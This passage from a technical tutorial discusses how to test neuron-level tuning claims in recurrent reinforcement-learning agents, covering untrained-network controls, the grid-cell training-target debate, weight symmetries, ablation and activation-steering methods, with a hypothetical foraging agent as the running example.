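| Merel and colleagues | Comparisons of populations; clamping groups of units | Not the main method |
| *Dissecting Zebrafish Hunting Behavior using Deep Reinforcement Learning trained RNNs* | Encoding of hunting state and prey location | Method not named in the abstract |

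## Untrained networks, training targets and codes spread over many units

Even a full set of per-unit scores for the forager would need a standard of comparison. Latitude might predict 12% of unit 137's variance, but it could also predict some of the variance in an untrained GRU's units, because that network's observations change with latitude too. The simplest control is a network with the same architecture and random weights. The researcher feeds it the same observations, fits the same regressions and compares the scores.

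### Why random weights produce tuning

The forager's observations vary with its position before any network processes them. It can see the edge of the arena from nearby, and the food and light levels change over an episode while it moves outwards. Each unit in a random network receives a random weighted sum of these inputs, so its activity is also partly related to position.

Suppose latitude accounts for 5% of the variance of each of many inputs, and the rest of each input is independent of the others. In a random sum, the contributions from latitude may cancel or add up. Latitude then predicts a share

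$$R^2 = \frac{0.05\,g^2}{0.05\,g^2 + 0.95}$$

of a unit's variance, where $g$ is roughly a random draw from a standard normal distribution, with a new draw for each unit. A unit with $g = 1$ scores 5%, and one with $g = 2$ scores 17%. About 4.6% of draws fall beyond ±2, so around 23 of 512 untrained units would score above 17%, well ahead of unit 137.

Recurrence raises these scores. The update gates of an untrained GRU typically start around $z = 0.5$, because their summed inputs are negative as often as positive. A unit with $z = 0.5$ averages its input over the last few steps. Latitude hardly changes in that time, but if the rest of the input fluctuates independently from step to step, averaging cuts the variance of that part to $z/(2-z)$ of its original value, which is a third. The score rises to 14% for the unit with $g = 1$ and to 39% for the one with $g = 2$.

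A random GRU forgets quickly, whereas a trained unit with an update gate near 0.01 can hold a value for a hundred steps or more. The trained network will therefore produce more chance matches with slow variables. The researcher still needs the episode-swap test to estimate how many, because the random network doesn't reproduce this slowness. Another option is to shuffle the trained weights within each matrix and leave the biases in place, which preserves any slowness that comes from the gate biases.

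### Whose path the network follows

The researcher can replay the trained agent's recorded observations through the random network, or let the untrained agent act for itself. A replay keeps every row of the design matrix the same, so the two sets of fits have the same coverage of the arena and correlations between predictors, and differ only in the network.

An untrained agent moves almost at random. A random walk of 400 steps typically ends about 20 cells from its start, so the recording would cover only the middle of the arena. This narrow coverage lowers the scores even if the units respond to latitude in the same way. For a unit with an $R^2$ of 0.5 over the whole arena, covering only a quarter of the latitude range reduces the variance of latitude to a sixteenth and $R^2$ to 0.06. The recording is useful as the starting point of a training curve, but it is a poor control for the trained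 network's scores.

Even with replay, the trained network's hidden state influences where the agent goes next, while the random network has no effect on the path. Some of the trained network's better fit, especially to future positions, could come from this influence. To check, the researcher can replay the same observations through a second agent trained with a different random seed, which has learned the task but does not affect the path.

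Unit 137 has no counterpart in a random network, so its score has to be compared with the whole distribution of scores from random networks, preferably from several seeds. If 5% of units in random networks score above 0.14, a score of 0.12 does not show that training produced unit 137's tuning.

### Place tuning in vision networks

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love tested how much spatial tuning arises without any spatial task. They built a virtual laboratory room and took pictures from 289 points in a small square area, facing 24 directions at each point. They passed the pictures through networks designed for object recognition, some trained on photographs and some with random weights. None of the networks were recurrent or received signals about movement.

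The researchers classified the units by criteria from neuroscience. For example, a place unit needed a region of high activity within a certain range of sizes, and a border unit had to be sufficiently more active along one wall than in the center. Many units in VGG-16, a standard image network, met the criteria for place, direction or border tuning, and a large number combined place and direction tuning. Networks with random weights also contained such units. Linear decoders trained on 30% of the points predicted position, direction and distance to the nearest wall at new points far better than chance, even when the network's weights were random.

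In the published reviews of the study, reviewers objected that these units may simply respond to particular views. The walls had distinctive features, and the direction units' activity also varied with place, unlike that of most head-direction neurons in the brain. Units tuned to place regardless of direction would have been the most convincing case, but they were a small minority. One reviewer argued that to explain away spatial neurons, the researchers would have to show that tuning in the brain is quantitatively no better than in the control, not just that a control exists. Luo and colleagues replied that they were offering a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain, and that researchers should test claims about special cell types against it.

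For the forager, a few tuned units in a random network would not invalidate a finding about the trained one, as long as the trained network's scores were clearly higher. The reviewers also objected that spatial neurons in rodents keep their tuning in the dark, which a network driven only by vision could not do. The researcher can test for this by blanking the forager's view for 20 steps. A unit in the random network should lose most of its tuning to latitude, while a unit that stores latitude should keep it.

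### Time tuning in agents

Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) applied the untrained control to recurrent agents in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*. They trained 50 agents, each with 128 recurrent units, on two tasks. In one, the agent saw two stimuli and had to choose the one that lasted longer. In the other, it saw a stimulus on the left or right, waited through a delay and then had to choose the opposite side, which requires memory but no timing. The researchers froze the weights and recorded 5,000 episodes.

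They looked for two types of unit that neuroscientists have described in animals. A unit counted as a "time cell" if its activity carried more information about elapsed time than shuffled data did, and as a "ramping cell" if its activity rose or fell steadily. Both types also had to behave reliably from trial to trial. Trained agents had both types in both tasks, with more ramping cells in the timing task.

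In untrained networks, almost every unit qualified as a time cell, but none qualified as a ramping cell. The network receives no input during the delay in the memory task, so its hidden state follows nearly the same course after each presentation of the same stimulus. Any unit whose activity changes during the delay therefore carries information about time. This means the time cells in the trained agents are not evidence of learned timing, although the ramping cells reflect training.

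Lin and colleagues then tested which part of training produced the ramps. They trained agents on the memory task with separate recurrent networks for the value estimate and the policy. Many of these agents failed to learn, but in those that did, the value network had time cells and ramping cells, while the policy network oscillated and had almost no ramping cells. An estimate of discounted reward changes as the reward gets closer, so a network that learns it can develop ramps even if the agent never has to measure time.

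Agents were also tested in a task where they could move around a triangular arena during the delay. Units again looked tuned to time, but when the researchers shuffled time, stimulus and location in turn, only shuffling location caused a significant loss of information. The apparent tuning to time may have come from the agent's location at each moment.

### Grid units and the choice of target

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can show that training mattered without showing which feature of the training was responsible. The best-known dispute about this concerns grid cells, whose peaks of activity form a triangular lattice. Neuroscientists connect these cells with path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Banino and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM on path integration and found units with grid-like maps. Many took this as evidence that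 a network develops grid cells because it needs to path-integrate.

Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like maps in a network that predicted its location from single images, without memory or path integration. They also placed pictures of digits and objects on an abstract plane and trained a network to predict each picture's position there. Some units in that network were active in scattered spots on the plane, but the spots did not form a lattice.

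"Ubiquitous" seems too strong given their own results. In the LSTM, the hexagonal pattern appeared only with a low learning rate and strict gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each training update). Higher learning rates gave square patterns. When the training targets covered only part of the room, the network still learned its task well but showed no apparent grid. Besides working on a spatial task, all the networks with grid-like maps learned to output position as a set of 256 overlapping bumps, an imitation of place cells.

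*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested the effect of the training target directly. The study trained over 11,000 networks on path integration in a simulated arena 2.2 meters wide, varying the architecture, the optimizer and the format in which the network had to report its position. Most networks learned to locate themselves to within 10 cm, but few developed grid units. None did when the target was a pair of coordinates, a distance and direction, or a set of plain Gaussian bumps. Grid units depended on a target in which a shallow trough surrounds each bump.

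The researchers counted a network as a possible success if even one unit passed a grid score of 0.8. The score comes from the correlation $c_\theta$ between the autocorrelation of a unit's map and a copy of it rotated by $\theta$ degrees:

$$\text{grid score} = \frac{c_{60} + c_{120}}{2} - \frac{c_{30} + c_{90} + c_{150}}{3}$$

Earlier studies of artificial networks classified units as grid cells using grid score thresholds between 0.3 and 0.37. Schaeffer and colleagues found units with scores as high as 1.3 that looked nothing like grid cells, because a unit's activity map can have the rotational symmetry that the score measures without repeating across the arena.

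**Why the trough matters.** The special target subtracts a wide bump from a narrow one, after scaling each so that its values over all target units add up to 1. If $d_i$ is the distance from the agent to the center of target unit $i$, the target is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-d_i^2/2\sigma_E^2}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j^2/2\sigma_E^2}} - \frac{e^{-d_i^2/2\sigma_I^2}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j^2/2\sigma_I^2}}$$

where $\sigma_E$ is the width of the narrow bump and $\sigma_I$ that of the wide one. A linear readout can reproduce such targets most efficiently if the hidden units contain the spatial waves that are strongest in them. Ignoring the arena's edges, the strength of a wave with wavenumber $k$ is

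$$P(k) \propto \Big(e^{-k^2\sigma_E^2/2} - e^{-k^2\sigma_I^2/2}\Big)^2$$

This is zero at $k = 0$ and has its peak at

$$k^* = \frac{2}{\sigma_E}\sqrt{\frac{\ln s}{s^2 - 1}}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_I}{\sigma_E}$$

If $\sigma_E$ is 12 cm and $\sigma_I$ is 24 cm, the strongest wave repeats every 78 cm, and a triangular lattice built from such waves has peaks about 90 cm apart. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing. If the target is a plain Gaussian bump, the strength is greatest at $k = 0$, so the target does not set a particular spacing.

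Requiring activity to be non-negative then makes the pattern hexagonal. Three waves of height 1 with directions 60° apart can add up to a pattern that ranges from −1.5 to 3, while the sum of two waves at right angles ranges from −2 to 2. The three-wave pattern varies more, but adding 1.5 is enough to keep it from going below zero, while the two-wave pattern needs 2.

The target therefore sets the spacing of the lattice in advance. In Schaeffer and colleagues' networks, the spacing did follow the width the programmer had chosen. Almost every network had a single spacing, whereas an animal's grid cells form several groups with different spacings. A series of earlier papers described a target in which both bumps had the same height, but their code used the version above. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried the equal-height target, it produced no grids. This fits the analysis, because for equal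 heights the strength is greatest at $k = 0$.

Sorscher and colleagues, whose models were the main subject of this criticism, had criticized Banino and colleagues' maps as indistinguishable from smoothed noise. They proposed the wave analysis to explain when real lattices should appear. On their account, the analysis explains why the results depend on the training target, and a theory that identifies the favorable conditions is more informative than an unexplained resemblance to the brain. But when Schaeffer and colleagues trained recurrent networks within the range of bump heights where the theory predicts lattices, most did not produce them. In one dense search, only one of 1,086 runs did better than the special target, and two runs with the same settings but different random seeds did not.

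Sorscher and colleagues published a rebuttal, and Schaeffer and colleagues responded with two more papers. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the exchange in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They consider the need for finely tuned parameters interesting but not fatal, since the brain could use those parameters. They are more concerned about the choice of training target, because plain Gaussians fit real place cells better than the chosen target does, and many targets that are more realistic produce no grids.

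Their review also supports a role for path integration. If a network only has to encode position, the wave analysis gives lattices in two orientations, 30° apart, which doesn't match the brain. Adding path integration aligns the lattices, because the same movement must then shift every unit's pattern in the same way. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells make sense as an efficient, nonlinear code for position that supports path integration. This is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' main finding that training on path integration alone rarely produces grid units.

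### The forager's target and task

ForageWorld's position loss trains the agent to output two coordinates, one of the target formats that produced no grid units. Finding no grid units in the forager would therefore be weak evidence about whether it path-integrates. If the head that outputs the coordinates is linear, it can most easily use units whose activity rises steadily in some direction. This format could explain why unit 137's activity rises steadily towards the north. With bump-shaped targets, the same agent might have developed units with local peaks, and a researcher might have described place cells instead of a latitude unit.

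Changing the task can also alter the tuning. In *Not so griddy*, Redman, Acosta and colleagues (2024) compared networks trained to track two agents at once with networks trained to track one. The two-agent networks had lower grid scores, higher border scores and units tuned to the agents' relative position. A one-agent network with half as many units did not reproduce this pattern, so reduced capacity alone doesn't explain the difference. But the training targets had also changed, because each target unit responded to the sum of both agents' bumps.

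According to *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, recurrent networks trained to reconstruct their sensory input tend to develop place-like units, while those trained on path integration develop grid-like ones. Any report of a per-unit result for the forager should therefore include the training losses and the format of every output, as well as the architecture.

### Rotating the units

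So far, each unit has been treated as something with a tuning of its own. In a linear network, this is partly an accident of how the weights were written down. Take two units with $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the agent's coordinates, independent and with equal variance. Rotating them by 45° gives

$$h_1' = \frac{x + y}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad h_2' = \frac{y - x}{\sqrt 2}$$

If $R$ is the rotation matrix, the researcher can replace the input weights $W$ by $RW$, the recurrent weights $U$ by $RUR^\top$ and the output weights $V$ by $VR^\top$. The rotations cancel at every step, so the network's outputs and the agent's behavior stay exactly the same. But the original network has one unit with an $R^2$ of 1 for $x$ and another with an $R^2$ of 1 for $y$, while each unit in the rotated network has an $R^2$ of 0.5 for $x$ and 0.5 for $y$. A researcher counting "pure" position units would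 find two in the original network and none in the rotated one.

Some summaries survive the rotation. The variance that $x$ explains, added up over the two units, is the same before and after. In general, the sum

$$\sum_j R_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h^j) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(h, x)\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

depends only on the length of the vector of covariances, which a rotation doesn't change. A population decoder without a penalty also performs equally well on both networks.

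A GRU's hidden state can't be rotated freely without changing the network's behavior, because the GRU applies tanh and the gates to each unit separately, and rotating before a tanh gives a different result from rotating after it. Its individual units are therefore more than an arbitrary choice of axes. But if two units have similar gates and stay close to zero, where tanh is nearly linear, rotating them would change the behavior very little. Training would then do little to favor units that each encode one variable over units that mix several.

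Two kinds of change to the units of any GRU still leave its outputs the same. The first is relabeling. Swapping units 137 and 138 along with all their weights doesn't affect what the network computes, so there is no point in looking for unit 137 in a second training run. The second is reversing the sign of a unit. Because $\tanh(-a) = -\tanh(a)$, a researcher can do this by changing the sign of the weights and bias that feed the unit's candidate value, and of all the weights from the unit to the gates, other units and outputs. The weight from the unit to its own candidate changes sign twice and so stays the same. Every gate and output keeps its value.

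With the usual random starting weights, positive and negative versions of a unit are equally likely, so the fitted weight of 0.4 for latitude could just as well have been −0.4 in another run. Averaging the weights across runs would give a value near zero even if every run had strong latitude units, so the comparison should use $R^2$ or the absolute size of the weights. If 60% of the tuned units in one network are more active in the north, that is a matter of chance. This symmetry doesn't hold for neurons, because a firing rate can't be negative and an increase in firing has its own biological effects.

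### When no unit stands out

A network can also hold information that is hard to see in any single unit. In *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory*, the noisy average maps of an evolved maze robot's 50 recurrent units suggest that the units did not carry place information individually. Yet matching all 50 at once identified the robot's exact bin 58% of the time, compared with about 1% by guessing. The average error was 3.1 bins, or 25 cm. Pooling many weakly tuned units can produce this result, as in the earlier example of a decoder that recovered latitude from 512 of them.

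The activity also predicted where the robot would turn. Before the first junction, it predicted which of four paths the robot was about to take in 41% of cases, and before two later junctions it predicted which of two paths in 77% and 69% of cases. It did not show which path the robot had just come from, although the task required remembering earlier visits. That memory may have been in a form that pattern matching can't detect.

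A random network might also locate the robot fairly well, because the units received a camera image and the maze had landmarks on its walls. Replaying the recorded sensor values through random networks would measure how much of the 58% came from the evolved weights.

Lin and colleagues found signs of a spread-out code in their agents by silencing units. They set time cells, ramping cells or randomly chosen units to zero throughout an episode, and performance fell equally in all three cases. When they also restored all the other units to their recorded values at every step, so that the damage couldn't spread through the recurrence, they had to silence many more units before performance dropped. The policy and value outputs evidently drew on many units at once, and units with clear tuning curves were no more important than others.

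Redman and colleagues report a similar contrast. Removing the units with the highest grid, border or band scores (band units are active in parallel stripes) hurt the one-agent networks more than removing random units did. The two-agent networks were less sensitive to losing any one type of unit. A code can therefore be spread more widely in one task than in another, even in networks of the same kind.

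### Simple features take up more variance

Researchers often rank variables by how much of the units' variance they explain, or by how many units are tuned to them. Lampinen and colleagues (2024, 2025) found a bias that affects both rankings. Simple features can account for much more of the variance in a network's representations than complex features, even when the network uses both equally.

An invented example shows how this is possible. Let $x$ be latitude, and let $p$ be 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds (the agent is hungry, or a predator is near) and −1 otherwise. Both have variance 1 and are independent. Each of the 512 units carries a mixture,

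$$h^j = 0.3\,u_j\,x + 0.1\,v_j\,p$$

where $u_j$ and $v_j$ are 1 or −1, in patterns that are uncorrelated across units. Latitude has an $R^2$ of 0.9 in every unit and $p$ has an $R^2$ of 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.2, all 512 units count as tuned to latitude and none to $p$. But a linear head can recover both exactly, using weights three times as large for $p$, and the agent's decisions can depend equally on the two.

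Noise in a brain might hide the smaller signal, but a frozen GRU has no such noise, so a signal of 0.1 is as usable as one of 0.3. The researcher could also miss $p$ completely if the design matrix has no column for the combination of hunger and predators.

Decoding both variables from the population would correct the ranking here, since they are equally decodable. The replay control also helps. Random units already vary with latitude because it is partly visible in the observations, but few of them will closely follow the combination of hunger and predators. If the $R^2$ for latitude is 0.10 in random units and 0.12 in trained ones, while the $R^2$ for $p$ rises from 0.00 to 0.05, training has added more to $p$, even though $p$ ranks lower.

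## Testing whether the agent uses what a unit appears to encode

Comparing unit 137 with units in untrained networks can show that training produced its tuning to latitude, but not that the tuning affects what the agent does. The forager's position head and policy head both read the hidden state, but the position head's output never reaches the policy. Training could therefore have produced a unit that tracks latitude closely but contributes only to the position report. To test whether the unit affects the agent's behavior, the researcher has to change its activity while the network runs, usually by ablation, which replaces the activity with a fixed or resampled value.

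### What the claim predicts

If the agent uses unit 137 for latitude, ablating the unit should make the agent end up too far north or south when it heads for something out of view, such as its starting point or an earlier food patch. The agent needs a remembered position mainly on these trips, because it sees only a few cells in each direction. Its east-west errors should be no larger than usual, and it should still walk straight to a lake it can see.

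The east–west error is a control, because damage that weakens the agent in general would increase both errors. The researcher should also record the position head's output. If ablation makes the predicted latitude less accurate but doesn't affect the return trips, the unit probably contributes to the prediction but not to the behavior.

Total reward is a much poorer measure, because it also falls if the agent can no longer judge its hunger or notice predators, and it may not fall at all if landmarks make up for the lost latitude information. Writing down the predicted error before running the test also helps, because one or two of the 33 logged quantities would probably change "significantly" by chance.

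### Choosing the units and their controls

The researcher ranks the units by how well latitude predicts their activity in held-out episodes, after allowing for hunger and elapsed time, and ablates, say, the top 20. For comparison, the researcher also ablates many groups of 20 units whose activity has little relation to latitude, one group at a time.

The control units should carry signals of similar size. If the policy head is linear, replacing unit $j$ with its mean changes the score of action $a$ by $-w_{aj}(h^j - \bar h^j)$. Summed over actions, the average squared change is

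$$\lVert w_j \rVert^2\, \mathrm{Var}(h^j)$$

A unit with three times the outgoing weight therefore has nine times the effect on this measure, whatever it encodes. Adding the same amount to every action's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the researcher should first subtract each unit's average weight across actions. Weights into the other units need matching too, but weights into the value head don't, because the frozen agent doesn't use its value estimate to choose actions.

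Unmatched controls can hide a real effect. *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (2016) describes a recurrent navigation network in which the units that drove the output most strongly tended to be the least spatially selective. In such a network, ablating random units could do more damage than ablating spatial units only because the random units have larger outgoing weights.

If training gave the latitude units large outgoing weights because latitude is useful, comparing them only with other strongly connected units hides part of their importance. This matched comparison tests whether latitude matters more than other signals of the same size, so the unmatched result is worth reporting too.

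### What to put in place of the activity

Setting a GRU unit to zero is the simplest ablation, but it can move the unit far outside its normal range. Suppose a unit's activity stays between 0.85 and 0.95. Setting it to zero shifts each action's score by about 0.9 times the unit's weight for that action at every step, while the unit's normal variation around 0.9 shifts the score by at most 0.05 times that weight. The agent may fail even if the unit carried almost no information, because the rest of the network was trained with the unit near 0.9.

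Clamping the unit to its mean avoids this problem, but isn't always less disruptive. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that clamping to the mean did more damage than clamping to zero in convolutional networks that classified small photographs. Their units were rectified, so they were often at zero in normal operation, which may explain the result. By contrast, a GRU unit that switches between −0.98 and 0.98 is almost never at zero, although zero is its mean.

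Copying the unit's activity from another episode guarantees realistic values, but it adds wrong information as well as removing the right information. If the unit's variance is $\sigma^2$, replacing its activity with the mean causes an average squared error of $\sigma^2$, and replacing it with an unrelated sample causes one of $2\sigma^2$. The researcher should copy a continuous stretch, because drawing a new value at each step would make a slowly changing unit jump around. Using the same time steps from the other episode preserves any trend that all episodes share, so the swap removes information about latitude but not about elapsed time.

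If zeroing a unit changes the agent's behavior, but clamping it to its mean and resampling it do not, the agent probably depends on the unit's usual activation level and not on what the unit encodes.

### Effects through the recurrence

A unit with no direct weight to the policy can still affect it through other units. Suppose unit $a$ stores latitude, unit $b$ copies it one step later, and only $b$ feeds the policy head. Replacing the value of $a$ at step $t$ leaves the policy at step $t$ unchanged but changes the policy at $t+1$. A researcher who checked only step $t$ would wrongly conclude that $a$ had no role.

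In a simulator, the researcher can easily separate the two routes by replacing the unit's value only in the copy of $h_t$ that goes to the heads, or only in the copy that goes into the next update.

The effect of a one-step ablation fades much sooner in a fast unit than in a slow one, so this test can make a fast unit look unimportant even if the agent relies on it constantly. Ablating at every step solves this problem, but the rest of the network then receives unfamiliar input for the whole episode, and the resulting errors can build up in units unrelated to latitude. Lin and colleagues limited these errors by restoring the other units to their recorded values.

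### Ten copies of one signal

Even a perfectly chosen ablation can miss a signal that several units share. Suppose ten units all equal the latitude $x$, and the policy reads their average:

$$y = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} h^j = x$$

Each unit has an $R^2$ of 1 with latitude. If the researcher sets $k$ of them to their mean of zero, the output becomes $(1 - k/10)\,x$. Removing one unit shrinks the output by only 10%, so each of the ten looks almost dispensable when tested alone.

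The effect on behavior can be even smaller. Suppose the agent is at $x = 0.5$, on its way back to the center, and its log-odds of moving south instead of north are $4y$.

| Units removed | Output $y$ | Probability of moving south | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 88% | South |
| 1 | 0.45 | 86% | South |
| 5 | 0.25 | 73% | South |
| 9 | 0.05 | 55% | South |
| 10 | 0 | 50% | Tie |

A greedy agent, which always takes the most probable action, behaves normally until the last of the ten latitude units is removed. The researcher should therefore ablate progressively larger groups of these units and compare the effect at each size with the effect of ablating matched groups. The reverse test is also useful, because restoring any one unit after removing all ten brings back the greedy agent's choice.

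The other units may also make up for the loss. *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* analyzes a model of spiking neurons in which silencing some neurons makes similarly tuned ones fire more, which preserves the signal as far as possible. If the ten latitude units behaved this way, removing one would raise the activity of each of the others by about 11%, and the output would not fall. A trained GRU may not compensate this way, but recording the remaining units during the ablation would show whether it does.

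### Replaying an episode or letting the agent act

In a replay, the researcher feeds recorded observations to the ablated network and compares its action probabilities with the intact network's. As in the Heist experiment, every version of the network follows the same path.

When an ablated agent is replayed along a path recorded from the intact agent, landmarks come into view as if the ablated agent had made every move correctly. These landmarks may restore information that the ablation removed, so a replay can make a memory unit look less important than it is.

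Letting the ablated agent act shows the practical consequences of the ablation, but small changes in its actions grow quickly. If ablation changed the agent's action on 2% of steps, about 87% of episodes would leave their original path within 100 steps. From then on the agent meets different cows and predators, and the activity of all 512 units changes. If it starves 800 steps later, the cause could be an error in its estimate of latitude or a single unlucky move.

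Running the agent with and without the ablation many times in the same arenas averages out chance differences. The replay can then show which decisions the ablation changed directly, and the free runs can show whether those changes led to north–south errors.

### Selective units in image classifiers

Much of the evidence on whether clearly tuned units matter comes from image classifiers, which have neither memory nor a path to follow. Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of image:

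$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for its preferred class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.3 for everything else scores 0.5.

They then ablated units one at a time and measured how much the network's test loss rose. Many highly selective units had little effect when ablated. In a network that read handwritten digits, selectivity had a rank correlation of just 0.095 with the increase in loss. In the networks trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

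Amjad and colleagues (2018) later confirmed this result for single units, but when they removed many units together, selectivity appeared to be useful. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) calls the benefit mild and attributes the disagreement to redundancy, as in the ten-unit example.

The measured effect of removing a unit also depended on the choice of outcome. Zhou and colleagues (2018) found that removing a selective unit could lower accuracy on some classes and raise it on others, so overall accuracy barely changed. The class that lost accuracy was not always the one the unit preferred. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that selectivity correlated only weakly (magnitude about 0.22) with the largest drop in accuracy for any one class. Total reward could similarly hide a north–south error by the forager.

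Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalized selectivity, instead of ablating units. In one network, a moderate penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, they reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only about 2% in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. The penalty also reduced the selectivity of the most selective weighted combination of units they could find, so the networks had not merely moved selectivity from individual units into combinations of them.

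These experiments show that a network can learn to classify images without very selective units. They don't show whether an ordinary network uses the selective units it has. Even if a forager could learn to find its way without latitude units, the standard forager might still depend on the ones it developed in training. Leavitt and Morcos also point out that their results cover only image classification.

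### Ablation in agents

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, ablated units in reinforcement learning agents that controlled a pole or pendulum. The policy network had layers of 400 and 300 units and no recurrence. While the agent acted, they zeroed a window of neighboring units that covered 5% to 90% of a layer, then moved the window along by ten units and repeated the test.

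Removing 30% of the first layer had no effect when the agent only had to balance a pole that was already upright. When the agent first had to swing the pole up, most such ablations lowered the return, but a few had little effect or raised it. Small ablations in the second layer sharply reduced performance in both tasks that involved a moving cart.

Meyes and colleagues removed windows of 20 units without regard to their tuning, and because the numbering of units in such a layer is arbitrary, each window is in effect a random group. In one task, removing units 100–119 or 270–289 made the agent fail, while removing many other windows did little harm. A researcher who compared 20 latitude units with a single control group could therefore get very different results depending on which units were in the control group.

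They also found that harmful ablations changed how strongly the surviving units correlated with the agent's actions, and they suggest that the agent needs the original pattern of correlations to succeed. But the damaged agents' own actions affected what they observed next. An agent that has dropped its pole encounters different states, which would change these correlations even if every surviving unit responded to its inputs as before. Replaying the intact agent's observations to the damaged agents would separate the two explanations.

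**Silencing grid units.** Banino, Barry and colleagues chose units by their tuning when they tested the navigation agent in *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*. One network tracked the agent's position, and about a fifth of the units in its output layer had grid-like maps. When the agent reached a hidden goal, it stored that layer's activity. A second network, an LSTM, received the stored and current activity and chose the agent's moves.

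Silencing the most grid-like units in the stored activity reduced the average score to 126.1, compared with 152.5 when the researchers silenced other units. At 10 points per arrival, the agent reached the goal about 12.6 times per episode instead of 15.3. The effect size was 0.38. If that is the difference between the averages in standard deviations, as is usual, an episode with other units silenced would score higher than one with the most grid-like units silenced only about 61% of the time.

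The result suggests that the grid-like units mattered more than the others, but showing that the grid pattern itself was responsible would require controls matched for variance and outgoing weight. The modest size of the loss is also hard to interpret, because the position network was trained with dropout, meaning that half of this layer was silenced at random on each training step. Dropout tends to produce spare copies of a network's signals. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with it tolerated ablation up to about the fraction silenced in training.

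In a more specific test, the researchers replaced the stored activity with activity from another place in the arena. The agent went directly to that place and circled it, although there was no goal there. This shows that the stored activity determined the destination, but not that the grid-like units were responsible, because the researchers replaced the activity of the whole layer.

To test whether spatially tuned units were needed, Luo, Mok and Love's *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* removed the units that best met its criteria for place, direction or border tuning and trained new linear decoders on the rest. Position, direction and distance to the wall remained almost as easy to decode, and removing random units had a similar effect.

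The new decoders could shift their weights to the remaining units, which an agent's frozen policy head can't do. If nine of the ten latitude units were removed, a retrained decoder would still recover latitude perfectly, while the original head's output would fall to a tenth of its previous value. Luo and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that spatial information was widespread, but not what a navigating agent would lose without the tuned units.

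### Changing a plan

Ablating a signal shows how the agent behaves without it. Setting the signal to a new value allows a sharper prediction, because the behavior should change in a specific direction. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. Planning ahead helps because a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

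The agent's recurrent network had three layers, each with 32 cell-state values for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues trained linear classifiers, or probes, to predict from a square's 32 values whether the agent would step onto that square again and, if so, whether it would next come from above, below, left or right. Other probes predicted which way the agent would next push a box off the square. Both kinds were far more accurate than probes that received only the raw observation.

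At this stage the evidence was still a fit. The probes' targets came from the agent's own later moves, so the activity might have accompanied a decision that the network made elsewhere. To test this, the researchers added a probe's weight vector for one outcome to the cell state at a chosen square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers designed puzzles with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route, until the agent or box had moved that way. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

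| Layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors are an important comparison because they diverted the agent in up to a third of cases. Their success rates also varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five sets of vectors. The 200 puzzles of each type were 25 designs in eight orientations, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 different designs would. Even so, the probe vectors did much better than the random ones in most of the tests, and damage alone would be unlikely to produce so many complete solutions by the intended route.

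A fit could not have shown that changing this activity changes the route. In the examples Bush and colleagues illustrate, the probes also decoded a new plan after the intervention, which suggests that the agent took the long route because its plan had changed. To support the broader claim that the agent plans, they made it stand still for the first five steps. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved over the 15 extra rounds of computation, as expected if the network was still refining a plan.

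Each vector changes 32 values at once, so the intervention does not identify the role of any single unit. It also does not show that the network normally varies along exactly the directions of these vectors, since a decoder can put weight on units that only cancel other signals, as in the example of $h_1 - h_2$.

A similar test for the forager would shift its latitude signal. Unit 137's fitted weight of 0.4 means that its activity rises by about 0.08 when the agent moves ten cells north. The researcher would add 0.08 to unit 137's activity and change every other latitude unit in proportion to its own weight. If the agent uses the signal to return to its starting point, it should stop about ten cells too far south.

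The researcher needs to choose the size of the push carefully in slow units, because these units carry each addition forward. With an update gate of 0.01, adding 0.08 at every step would build up towards 8, far outside the unit's range. To hold the shift steady, the researcher should add 0.08 once and then only 1% of that at each later step.

### What tuning and lesions can miss

Jonas and Kording (2017) raise a more general objection in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a simulation of a chip that engineers already understand at every level. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked which video games could still start, as *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* describes.

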